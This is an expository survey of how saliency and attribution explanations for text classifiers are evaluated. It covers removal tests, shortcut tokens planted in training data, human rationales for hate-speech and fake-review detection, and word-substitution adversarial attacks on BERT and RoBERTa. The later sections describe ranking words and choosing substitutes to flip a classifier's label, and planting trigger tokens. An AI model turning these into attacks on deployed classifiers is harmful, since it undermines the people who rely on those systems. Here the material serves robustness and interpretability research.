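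The map that highlights "but" does slightly better than the reader's marks, although it looks less reasonable. The reader's marks also do well, mainly because they include "wonderful". People's marks did well in Randl and colleagues' test too.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when a text repeats its evidence. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was superb and wonderful" a 0.98 probability of being positive, 0.95 without "wonderful" and 0.96 with "wonderful" alone. Marking only "wonderful" gives an excellent sufficiency score of 0.02 but a poor comprehensiveness score of 0.03, because "superb" remains. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal tests assume each part of the text contributes independently. That assumption is false for this sentence and for "not good".

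The main weakness of these tests, as with occlusion, is that removing words creates texts unlike those in the training data. Keeping only a few words makes this worse, because it leaves fragments such as "waiter wonderful" that don't resemble real reviews. If removing "the" and "was" also lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.60, much of the drop in the table could come from broken sentences. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) is named after this problem, and Sarpong and Commey list it as a common failure of attribution methods too. LIME and occlusion may therefore do well on removal tests partly because they also remove words and so share the tests' distortion.

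A researcher can compare the drop with the drop from removing the same number of random words, but random deletions may damage the sentence in a different way. Retraining the classifier on texts with missing words would make such texts part of its normal input, but the test would then evaluate the retrained classifier instead of the original.

### Planting a cue in the training data

Another way to test an attribution method is to decide in advance what the classifier will use. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this by planting artificial cues, or shortcuts, in film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

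For the simplest shortcut, they took texts from a collection, inserted an invented token such as "#0" or "#1" at a random position in each, and labeled each text based only on the token. They added these texts to the original collection, making it 20% larger, and trained a classifier on the mixture. They trained a second classifier of the same type on only the original collection.

They then ran both kinds of classifier on new texts in which the token determined the label. The classifiers trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7% correctly, so they had learned the shortcut. Those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance level, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. On ordinary texts, the shortcut classifiers were almost as accurate as the others.

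A faithful attribution method should rank the planted token first. This test avoids the main weakness of removal tests because it deletes nothing and the classifier has seen texts with planted tokens during training.

Bastings and colleagues also planted shortcuts made of two tokens. In one version, "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if another special token was present. In another, the order of "#0" and "#1" determined the label. Real classifiers learn similar shortcuts, in which no single token is enough to determine the label. Earlier studies found that when a film review includes a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT largely ignores the rest of the text.

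The table shows each method's worst and best results across the three collections and three shortcuts. Each result is the share of planted tokens that the method ranked first for single-token shortcuts or in the top two for the others.

| Attribution method | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size of its values | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of its values | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
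| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The overall size of the gradient worked best for BERT, but in the recurrent network it often found only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the recurrent network, but as few as 35% of the planted tokens when the shortcut had two tokens. Small choices also had large effects. With integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from a mask token to padding lowered the score for single-token shortcuts in full film reviews from 0.99 to 0.28.

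If a classifier is known to rely on a planted token, such as "#0", a map that doesn't highlight that token is wrong. Human rationales can't provide this test, because no reader would mark "#0" as a reason to call a film good. An agreement score would therefore count the correct map as a failure.

The two kinds of test sometimes favour the same choice. Atanasova and colleagues found that averaging the values instead of using their size also lowered BERT's agreement with people, although they measured this for gradient times input. But only the planted-token test shows that the choice that agreed better with people was also more faithful.

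A method that passes this test may still explain an ordinary text incorrectly, because a classifier may combine many weak cues there. The results also come from only one training run per setting. For two-token shortcuts, perfect accuracy shows that the classifier used the combination, but not that both tokens should get equally high scores.

### Fake hotel reviews

The words people mark as important are an especially poor standard when people can't do the task. One example is telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A widely used collection contains 800 genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by crowdworkers who imagined a stay. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that people labelled 51.1% of a sample correctly, hardly better than guessing. A simple classifier that adds up word weights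 reached 87%. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that put human accuracy at about 60%, but its own classifiers reached 88% and 90%.

Classifiers associate the word "Chicago" with fake reviews. Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention more specific places. Readers find this reason hard to work out from highlights alone. In a study with 16 graduate students, all 12 who saw highlighted examples were confused about why certain words pointed to fake or genuine reviews, and they made up their own reasons. One memorised the words as a list: "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

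The word "Chicago" may be less useful for detecting fake hotel reviews when the writers know the city or the hotels are elsewhere. But if the classifier relies on that word, a correct saliency map has to highlight it. A map that highlighted exaggerated praise instead might look more reasonable and still be wrong.

People's trust is also a poor test of these explanations. When Lai and Tan showed people the classifier's label with highlighted words, they followed the label 78.7% of the time. With randomly highlighted words, they followed it 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than when they saw the label alone.

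Explanations designed around people's own reasoning can be even more appealing. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. The signs they mentioned included contradictions, a promotional tone and a lack of drawbacks. The researchers then prompted a language model to explain its verdicts in these terms. For six reviews, 166 people compared these written explanations with words highlighted by layer-wise relevance propagation. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favour the written explanations, the averages were 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust.

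Naveed and colleagues prompted the language model to judge each review itself and give reasons that people would recognise. The prompt didn't require those reasons to match the evidence that determined the verdict, and the study didn't test whether they did. The study is good evidence that people prefer such explanations, but their extra trust in them may not be justified. The ratings for satisfaction, trust and understanding were also so closely related that they may reflect one general preference.

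### Predicting the classifier from its explanations

If an explanation describes a classifier accurately, it should help someone predict what the classifier will do with new texts. Arora and colleagues tested this on fake hotel reviews with 173 participants, about 25 for each type of explanation. Each person guessed the classifier's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident without changing the writer's experience of the hotel. Participants saw highlights during 20 training reviews but not during 10 test reviews, because highlights can give away the label.

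None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. For BERT, people guessed correctly 57% of the time without explanations and 56% to 61% with them. Even the exact word weights of a simple classifier didn't help people predict its labels.

Editing the reviews revealed differences that guessing had missed. The table shows how often people changed BERT's label in the test reviews.

| Explanation during training | Labels changed in the test |
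|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| LIME | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 21.3% |
| The same weights, plus lists of the strongest words | 31.6% |

The imitation was a simple classifier trained to copy BERT's labels, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of the additional hotel reviews that Arora and colleagues collected. In the test, only the version with word lists was clearly better than no explanation. People may remember which words push a classifier towards "fake" without being able to work out the combined effect of all the words in a review. A general list may also be easier to apply to a new review than highlights from 20 old ones.

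More recent studies often use a language model to make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, tests three models on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, receives a model's answer to one question and predicts that model's answer to the other, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how much each explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions.

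| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's explanation after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution results reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word with the highest attribution score | −1.1 to 0.6 |

For Llama 3, the top-scoring sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points and a random sentence by only 4.5, so the attribution scores identified useful text. But when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions, the gain from the top-scoring sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from Llama's reasoning was still 17.9.

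The explanations may have helped partly by supplying facts rather than by showing how the models work. The published prompts for the predictor don't include the Wikipedia passage, so an explanation that quotes it could provide facts needed for the second question. This would also explain why quoting a sentence helped much more than rewording it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own, so most of its value probably came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

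## Can a classifier be trained to rely on the words people choose?

Researchers can easily train a classifier's attention to match the words people mark, but the classifier's labels may still depend on other words. Training that makes it depend more on the marked words can also make it less accurate.

### Adding human marks to the training loss

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Ordinary training uses only a label loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Training on human rationales adds a penalty when the network's attention differs from people's marks. The version in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* is

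$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if people marked the token and 0 otherwise. Other versions replace attention with another attribution score, such as gradient times input, or measure the mismatch differently. The classifier needs the marks only during training.

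The weight $\alpha$ controls how much a mismatch adds to the total loss compared with a wrong label. Suppose the network puts 0.6 of its attention on "wonderful" and 0.4 on "but" in the restaurant review, while people marked "waiter" and "wonderful". The mismatch is 0.147. Splitting the attention equally between "waiter" and "wonderful" lowers it to 0.056, the minimum here because attention weights must add up to one. With $\alpha = 10$, this change lowers the total loss by 0.91. The label loss is 0.22 when the correct label has a probability of 0.80, so moving the attention lowers the total loss more than raising that probability to 1 would. With $\alpha = 0.05$, moving the attention lowers the total loss by less than 0.005.

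Masked rationale prediction trains the network on people's marks before it learns the labels. The network receives a text, along with whether people marked some of its words, and learns to predict whether they marked the others. Developers then fine-tune it on the labels in the usual way. The network may retain what it learned about the words people choose, but this second stage doesn't penalise it for not using them.

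### What supervised attention changed on hate speech

Muscato and colleagues compared these methods in May 2026 on *HateXplain* and its Portuguese counterpart, *HateBRXplain*. The table gives their English results, along with results from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* for a BERT classifier trained only on labels. All the explanations are attention weights.

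| Training | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Older *HateXplain* baseline | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Supervised attention | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Supervised attention matched people's marks far better than the older baseline did, with almost the same accuracy. Both systems learned from human marks, so the comparison shows the effect of using those marks differently. The English figures for the older systems and for supervised attention with majority marks are identical to those in the earlier work, so they probably don't come from an independent replication.

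The IoU-F1 of 0.539 is an achievement in one respect, because the network had to predict people's marks on posts it had not seen. But the score measures the same attention weights that the training adjusted. These weights come from only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, and the classifier can also use information from the others. A high score therefore shows that this head learned to pick out words people would mark, but it doesn't show that those words determine the label.

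Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test the label more directly, with mixed results. Removing the highlighted words lowered the classifier's confidence by about as much as before (0.417 against 0.424), so the new highlights were no more necessary to the prediction. Sufficiency improved from 0.160 to slightly below zero, which means the classifier became slightly more confident when it saw only the highlighted words. However, LIME's highlights for the older classifier already had a sufficiency of 0.004, so most of this improvement could come from highlighting better words, without any change in how the classifier works.

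Varying $\alpha$ gives a cleaner comparison because the rest of the setup stays the same. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 100, the head's IoU-F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, and it had already reached 0.397 at $\alpha = 0.05$. The classifier's F1 on the labels stayed between about 0.67 and 0.69, and its AUC for telling hateful from normal posts about the same groups stayed between 0.71 and 0.72. The classifier could have changed what it based its predictions on without changing these averages, but the averages are not evidence that it did.

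In Portuguese, supervised attention reached an accuracy of 0.904 and an IoU-F1 of 0.716, compared with 0.902 and 0.447 for masked rationale prediction. Ordinary classifiers also did well when explained with SHAP. For one using the same Portuguese version of BERT, SHAP's highlights had an IoU-F1 of 0.660 and a comprehensiveness of 0.846, compared with a comprehensiveness of 0.454 for supervised attention. The SHAP results come from earlier work on a sample of the offensive comments, so small differences mean little, but the results suggest that an ordinary classifier may already use many of the words people mark.

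### Majority marks or graded ones?

The table compares Muscato and colleagues' results for supervised attention with majority marks and with graded marks (the share of annotators who marked each word). The last column gives the distance between the classifier's label probabilities and the annotators' votes, where lower is better.

| Collection and marks | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | Average precision | Distance from label votes |
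|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.180 |
| English, graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.120 |
| Portuguese, majority | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.061 |
| Portuguese, graded | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.048 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally work better. Their evidence is good for reproducing disagreement about labels, but mixed for agreement on words. Scores were better with graded marks on two of the three English measures and worse on all three Portuguese ones. The graded versions also learned from graded labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marks. The loss function also mattered, since graded marks gave an IoU-F1 of only 0.372 in English with another loss.

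A version trained on randomly sampled tokens had the highest English IoU-F1, at 0.557. It is unclear from the description whether the sample came from the whole post or only from words that someone had marked. If it came from the whole post, the result would cast serious doubt on IoU-F1 as a measure of learning from people. In Portuguese, random tokens scored 0.373, much lower than majority marks, so human choices clearly helped there.

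### Does the classifier use the words it highlights?

A better test scores the classifier with attribution methods that the training did not target. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran this test on a transformer trained on film-review sentences. They trained one version to match its final-layer attention to people's marks while it learned the labels. In a stricter version, they used attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, and kept its mismatch with people's marks close to the lowest value they could achieve.

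The table gives the AUC between each method's scores and the human marks, averaged over 15 training runs. ALTI and DecompX are attribution methods that trace each token's contribution through the network's layers.

| Measured with | Ordinary training | Attention trained to match | Rollout forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer attention | 0.356 | 0.786 | 0.632 |
| Attention rollout | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.891 |
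| Gradient times input | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.676 |
| ALTI | 0.590 | 0.645 | 0.879 |
| DecompX | 0.575 | 0.578 | 0.813 |
| F1 on the labels | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.911 |

Training the final-layer attention more than doubled that attention's score but barely changed most of the other scores. This is possible because earlier layers mix information between words. By the final layer, the network's representation of "waiter" can contain information about "but". The network can then put its final attention on "waiter", as people want, and still use "but" to choose the label.

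Forcing rollout to match the words people marked changed every measure, so this classifier probably did rely more on those words. It was also less accurate than with ordinary training, on similar sentences and on reviews from other sources. On Yelp, for example, its F1 was 0.924, compared with 0.944 for ordinary training. The version with trained attention scored 0.951 on Yelp, although it showed little sign of relying more on people's words. Better results on new kinds of text therefore don't prove that a classifier relies more on the words people choose. Ferreira and colleagues tested only sentiment and one pre-trained network, so the loss of accuracy may differ for other tasks and networks.

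Explanations can even become more like human ones without any change to the classifier. *Learning to Explain* trains a small separate network to turn BERT's attention weights into highlights that resemble human rationales, and leaves BERT unchanged. On *HateXplain*, these highlights had a token F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 existing methods. The small network was trained on sentiment and grammar rationales, mostly written by a language model, and on none from *HateXplain*.

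### Do rationales improve the labels?

Human marks, or rationales, could still be worth collecting if they made classifiers more accurate, as they did for Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews in 2007. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, published by Kamp and colleagues in November 2025, tested whether they do on six datasets with four small transformers. Kamp and colleagues trained each network's final-layer attention on rationales and compared the resulting model with an ordinary version, using three training runs per setting. The table shows the rationale-trained model's F1 score divided by the ordinary model's, with the ordinary score in brackets. A ratio above 1 means rationales helped.

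| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments, familiar topics | 1.01 (0.808) | 0.93 (0.741) | 1.01 (0.733) | 0.99 (0.677) |
| Finding arguments, new topics | 1.14 (0.692) | 0.93 (0.712) | 0.97 (0.702) | 0.97 (0.674) |
| Film-review sentiment | 1.00 (0.898) | 1.00 (0.864) | 1.03 (0.748) | 1.00 (0.676) |
| *HateXplain*, union of marks | 1.01 (0.660) | 1.07 (0.582) | 1.22 (0.499) | 1.02 (0.542) |
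| *HateXplain*, intersection of marks | 0.99 (0.673) | 1.03 (0.621) | 1.14 (0.547) | 1.02 (0.541) |
| e-SNLI | 1.00 (0.894) | 1.00 (0.860) | 0.98 (0.807) | 0.99 (0.706) |

The remaining two datasets, which involved recognising names and types of phrase, also gave mixed results. BERT's improvement on new topics is the best evidence for the method. Training with rationales raised its F1 from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its score on familiar topics, as one would expect if the rationales steered it away from words tied to particular topics. But the other three networks did worse on new topics with rationales than without them, so the benefit doesn't reliably extend to other networks.

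The scores on *HateXplain* don't support Kamp and colleagues' suggestion that the union of annotators' marks is more useful than the intersection. They based it on the union's ratios, which were usually higher. Training on the marks raised ModernBERT's score from an average of 0.499 to about 0.61 with the union, and from an average of 0.547 to about 0.62 with the intersection. The union's ratio was larger because its starting score was lower, and Pythia shows the same pattern.

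Kamp and colleagues also tested whether rationales with good sufficiency scores were more useful for training, but found no reliable relationship across datasets. Within datasets, the classifier was sometimes more likely to label a text correctly when the unmarked words added a lot to its confidence in the correct label. This is partly arithmetic, because with two labels, a classifier that gives the correct label over 0.5 more probability from the full text than from the marked words alone must have chosen that label. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a network could learn to identify the marked words.

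### More marks or more documents?

Annotators could label more texts instead of marking words. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using pathology reports from American cancer registries. Their classifiers had to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer came from. The researchers added each rationale to the training data as a separate short document, because using rationales to train attention had worked less well in early experiments.

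The table shows results for two versions of a transformer pre-trained on medical text, one with an extra attention mechanism for phrases. Macro F1 gives rare and common cancer sites equal weight.

| Training data | Accuracy, basic version | Accuracy, phrase version | Macro F1, basic version | Macro F1, phrase version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| The same reports and 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.904 | 0.571 | 0.617 |
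| The same reports and 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.611 | 0.625 |
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.780 | 0.437 | 0.426 |
| Reports without the marked words | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.553 | 0.579 |

Rationales helped a little, but the same number of extra reports helped more. A report averaged 594 words and a rationale only 14, so the extra reports contained far more information, though they may also have taken longer to label. Marking a few words while reading a report could take little extra time, and Metzner and colleagues agree that collecting the label and rationale together gives the most benefit for the effort. If reports already have labels, they recommend labelling new reports instead of going back to mark words in the old ones.

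The last row of the table shows that removing every marked word from the training reports hardly changed accuracy, though it did more harm on rare cancer sites. Pathology reports contain plenty of other evidence, so a classifier can be accurate without the words an expert would choose. Adding rationales increased the overlap between the phrase version's attention and experts' marks, but for one of its two attention mechanisms, adding extra reports increased the overlap about as much.

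### When the training is worth doing

The case for training on rationales is strongest when a classifier has learned an accidental cue and people can mark better evidence, as with BERT's gain on new topics. Supervised attention can also change the probabilities a classifier gives for a single post. For one hateful post that compared refugees to rabid foxes, it moved the attention to words people had marked and raised the probability of "hate speech" from 7% to 39%. The classifier still labelled the post "offensive", with a probability of 60%.

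Readable highlights can be useful even if the classifier doesn't depend on them. A moderator with hundreds of posts to check may work faster if the display highlights the words people would probably object to. Developers can also choose what kind of reason to highlight. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), for example, trains attention on words that experts marked as expressing moral concerns such as harm or fairness. But the display should describe these highlights as a prediction of what people would mark. If it presents them as the classifier's reasons, a developer could miss the cues the classifier actually relies on.

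To show that the training changed those reasons, researchers need to test the classifier's behaviour. They could adapt the planted-token test by adding "#0" to most of the hateful training posts and leaving it unmarked in the human rationales. They would then train one classifier with the rationales and one without. If adding "#0" to harmless posts makes both classifiers call them hateful equally often, the rationales haven't stopped the classifier from relying on the token, even if its attention falls only on words people would choose.

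## Can human judgement stand in for the model's word importance in adversarial testing?

Human judgement might be able to stand in for the model's word importance. But participants in the main study of people doing adversarial testing saw the classifier's own word scores, so the study can't show how well people would do without them. Many automated tests replace individual words to find adversarial examples, which are slightly changed texts that a classifier gets wrong. These tests need a way to decide which words to try first.

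### Why the tests rank words

"The food was cold but the waiter was wonderful" has nine words, and with five possible substitutes for each, there are over ten million altered versions. A common shortcut is for the software to rank the words by occlusion, then try substitutes for each word in that order until the label changes. Each run of the classifier is called a query. Ranking the nine words takes nine queries, and trying the substitutes for "wonderful" takes five more. A person who picked "wonderful" without the ranking would save the first nine queries.

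Ranking the words can take up most of the queries for a long text, so it matters how much the ranking helps. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared ranked search with search in a random order. The table gives their results for BERT, with substitutes from word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, and from two databases of word meanings, HowNet and WordNet.

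| Texts and source of substitutes | Labels changed, ranked order | Queries | Labels changed, random order | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, word vectors | 33.2% | 187 | 29.9% | 61 |
| Yelp reviews, HowNet | 92.3% | 344 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Yelp reviews, WordNet | 55.3% | 232 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Film reviews, word vectors | 17.8% | 28 | 17.6% | 12 |
| Film reviews, HowNet | 53.6% | 58 | 48.8% | 49 |
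| Film reviews, WordNet | 55.6% | 40 | 53.4% | 24 |

Ranking made a large difference in only one of the six cases. In the other five, the random order did almost as well because the search could keep changing words until it reached the important ones. The random order probably required more changes, which matters if the altered text has to look natural. Without a limit on the number of changes, the success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether people or the model are better at picking words.

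Ranking words by the effect of removing them is also an imperfect measure here, because the test replaces words instead. "Wonderful" may strongly affect the classifier's prediction and still have no substitute that changes the label. When Yoo and colleagues combined each word's importance with the effect of its best substitute, the success rate on film reviews with HowNet rose from 53.6% to 73.6%, though the search needed 205 queries instead of 58. So even a person who reproduced the removal ranking perfectly would miss some of the best words to replace.

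### What 43 people did

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to create adversarial examples by hand. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, that correctly labelled 93.8% of film reviews as positive or negative. After some practice tasks, each worker tried to change the classifier's labels for four reviews by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. The screen coloured each word by its importance to the classifier and showed the new prediction after every attempt. The workers produced 170 usable examples.

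The researchers then ran four algorithms on the same reviews. TextFooler ranks the words and replaces them with similar ones. BAE also ranks them, but uses BERT to suggest substitutes that fit the context. Genetic and SememePSO keep a population of altered texts and improve it over many rounds. Other people rated the results for sentiment and naturalness.

| Who made the changes | Labels changed | Share of those that kept their sentiment | Average queries for a valid success |
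|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People changed more labels than Genetic or BAE did, but they also changed the sentiment more often. Multiplying the first two columns gives a valid success rate of 28% for people, 33% for Genetic, 35% for BAE, 82% for SememePSO and 92% for TextFooler. These rates are approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral.

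In a practice task that didn't require them to preserve meaning and grammar, the workers changed 86% of the labels. Their main difficulty therefore seems to have been finding acceptable substitutes rather than finding words that mattered. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did even worse than the crowdworkers when they had to preserve the meaning.

Mozes and colleagues conclude that people produce adversarial examples of similar quality far more efficiently than algorithms, since people needed about 11 queries where one algorithm needed about 140,000. This comparison exaggerates the advantage because the human count leaves out the queries used to colour the words. Colouring a 200-word review takes about 200 queries, which would bring the human total to roughly 211, not far below the 293 needed by BAE, another algorithm.

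The 140,000 figure is also a poor measure of how many queries ranking needs, because SememePSO doesn't rank words. When Yoo and colleagues tested the same kind of search on BERT with Yelp reviews and HowNet, it used 62,346 queries, while ranked search used 344 and succeeded almost as often (92.3% against 96.6%). Most of the gap between people and SememePSO therefore comes from SememePSO's search method. The workers also took 111 minutes on average to do the task, though the times varied so much that some may have taken long breaks. Mozes and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer comparison would limit the algorithms to as many attempts as people made.

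The low number of attempts does suggest that people who can see which words matter, and how the classifier responds, often find a workable substitute quickly. But finding a substitute is a different skill from knowing which words matter without being shown.

### Did people pick the words the classifier relied on?

A follow-up paper, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), examined the words the workers had replaced, using only examples that kept their sentiment. Workers were more likely to succeed when they replaced words that were more important to the classifier (correlation 0.26). Importance had almost no correlation with the order in which they chose words (−0.05, where a negative number means they tended to choose important words earlier).

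The correlation with success is modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation, and it doesn't show that people could recognise important words. Some reviews may have been easier to attack. If a classifier's confidence depends heavily on one or two words, those words have high importance scores and the label is easier to change, whoever picks the words.

The correlation between importance and the order of replacement is just as hard to interpret, because it compares the replaced words only with each other. Workers could have replaced the ten most important words in every review, in no particular order, and the correlation would still be near zero. It would be better to compare the words they replaced with the words they left alone. Pooling the reviews may also hide a preference for important words, since all the importance scores in a review are small when the classifier is almost certain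 of its label.

The colours also make any positive result ambiguous, because workers who favoured important words might have known which ones mattered or just followed the colours. Mozes and colleagues note that they can't tell whether anyone used the colours, but they also describe the results as showing that people tend to use word importance. The study therefore doesn't measure unaided human judgement, and its correlations don't show how well people and the model agree on which words matter.

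The workers and the algorithms replaced broadly similar kinds of words. According to a sentiment dictionary, 22.9% of the words the workers replaced carried sentiment, compared with 16.5% to 21.8% for the algorithms. Only the difference from BAE, which had the lowest share, was statistically significant. The workers therefore did not concentrate on emotional words, even though people can overrate such words when they judge what a model used.

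People differed from the algorithms more clearly in the substitutes they chose than in the words they replaced. About 21% of people's substitutes carried sentiment, the same share as SememePSO's, compared with 4% to 14% for the other algorithms. People also chose more common substitutes than the algorithms did. Theirs were typically a little over half as common in the classifier's training data as the original words, while the algorithms' were between about a quarter and a twelfth as common.

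### A second classifier as the stand-in

A tester could also rank words using another classifier and apply that ranking to the target. This works to the extent that the two classifiers rely on the same words. In an unusually favourable test of this, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of transformers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers that choose the label. They then compared the most important quarter of the tokens in each text. With SHAP scores, the average intersection-over-union was 0.65 across four datasets and four kinds of transformer. At that level, two models share about four in five of their top tokens, compared with one in four by chance.

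Some of the overlap came from the attribution methods. Zafar and colleagues compared each trained classifier with one whose final layers still had random values but whose other layers kept their general language training. With the plain gradient, the overlap was 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.68 between two trained classifiers. With SHAP, the overlap was 0.65 between two trained classifiers and only 0.29 when one had random final layers. So a tester who used gradients could believe that two classifiers had learned to use the same words when the scores mostly reflected something they shared before learning the task.

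A tester is unlikely to have such a close copy, and different kinds of classifier match less well. Lai and colleagues found that linear classifiers and BERT shared only about three of their ten most important words. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied 63 classifiers, altering texts to fool one and then testing the altered texts on the others. The table shows how often the altered news texts also fooled the second classifier.

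| Altered to fool | Also fooled a recurrent network | Also fooled BERT or a close relative |
|---|---|---|
| A recurrent network | 45% | 19% |
| BERT or a close relative | 36% | 40% |

How a classifier splits up text made the largest difference, more than its architecture or size. Classifiers that read individual characters were especially poor stand-ins for those that read words. These rates depend on the replacement words as well as on which words were replaced, so a failure doesn't prove that the classifiers relied on different words. Yuan and colleagues examined word importance directly for one news item about a computer company. Most classifiers depended mainly on the same three words, "Storage", "servers" and "HP", but BERT and its relatives spread importance over more words, and the character-based classifiers showed a third pattern.

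Combining several classifiers worked better. Yuan and colleagues used six of them to derive general rules about which words to replace and with what. Averaged over all 63 classifiers, the rules changed 69.0% of labels on news texts without querying the classifier under test. A search that did query it changed 69.1%, using about 176 queries per text. For BERT alone, both methods changed 33% of labels on news, but on film reviews the rules changed 58% and the search 79%. The overall average slightly overstates the rules' success because it includes the six classifiers used to derive them. However, similar rules for classifying pairs of sentences also came close to a querying search on three classifiers that weren't used to derive them.

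No study has compared people and second classifiers directly at this task. The existing figures favour a closely related classifier. An overlap of 0.65 corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.79, whereas BERT's attention scored 0.50 against people's marks on *HateXplain*. The texts, methods and cut-offs differ, so the comparison is rough. There is also good reason to expect a second classifier to do better if it learned from the same data, because it probably picked up the same accidental cues. For example, another classifier trained on the newsgroup messages could rank "Posting" as important, while a person would almost certainly ignore it.

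*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) found that changes suited to human judges and changes suited to classifiers had different effects, which is a further reason not to treat people and classifiers as interchangeable.

### People as judges of the altered text

Human judgement is also used in these tests to decide whether an altered text is a fair example. The text must keep its original meaning, or the classifier may be right to change the label. It may also have to look natural, for example if the test concerns fake reviews that other customers will read.

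Checking only the overall sentiment is a weak test of meaning. One review in the 2021 study described a film as "one of the dullest movies", and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", almost reversing the phrase. Raters still gave the whole review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. The example counted as valid, so TextFooler's 93% is evidence that its changes usually preserved sentiment, but not that they preserved meaning.

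People are also inconsistent judges of whether a text looks natural. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked crowdworkers to rate film-review sentences from 1 (certainly written by a person and unaltered) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). The original sentences averaged 2.05. Sentences altered by Genetic and TextFooler averaged 2.23 and 2.24, not significantly different from the originals. A method that introduces typing errors averaged 2.55, and BAE, which also introduced the most grammatical errors in the 2021 study, averaged 2.68.

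The raters behind these averages often disagreed. All three raters gave the same score to only 43 of the 315 sentences that had three ratings. Even the original sentences received the top score for naturalness only 39% of the time. A tester can therefore use such ratings to compare methods over many texts, but one person finding a text odd isn't a good enough reason to reject it. When Tonni and colleagues told raters that most of the sentences were altered, the overall average rose slightly, from 2.35 to 2.60, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

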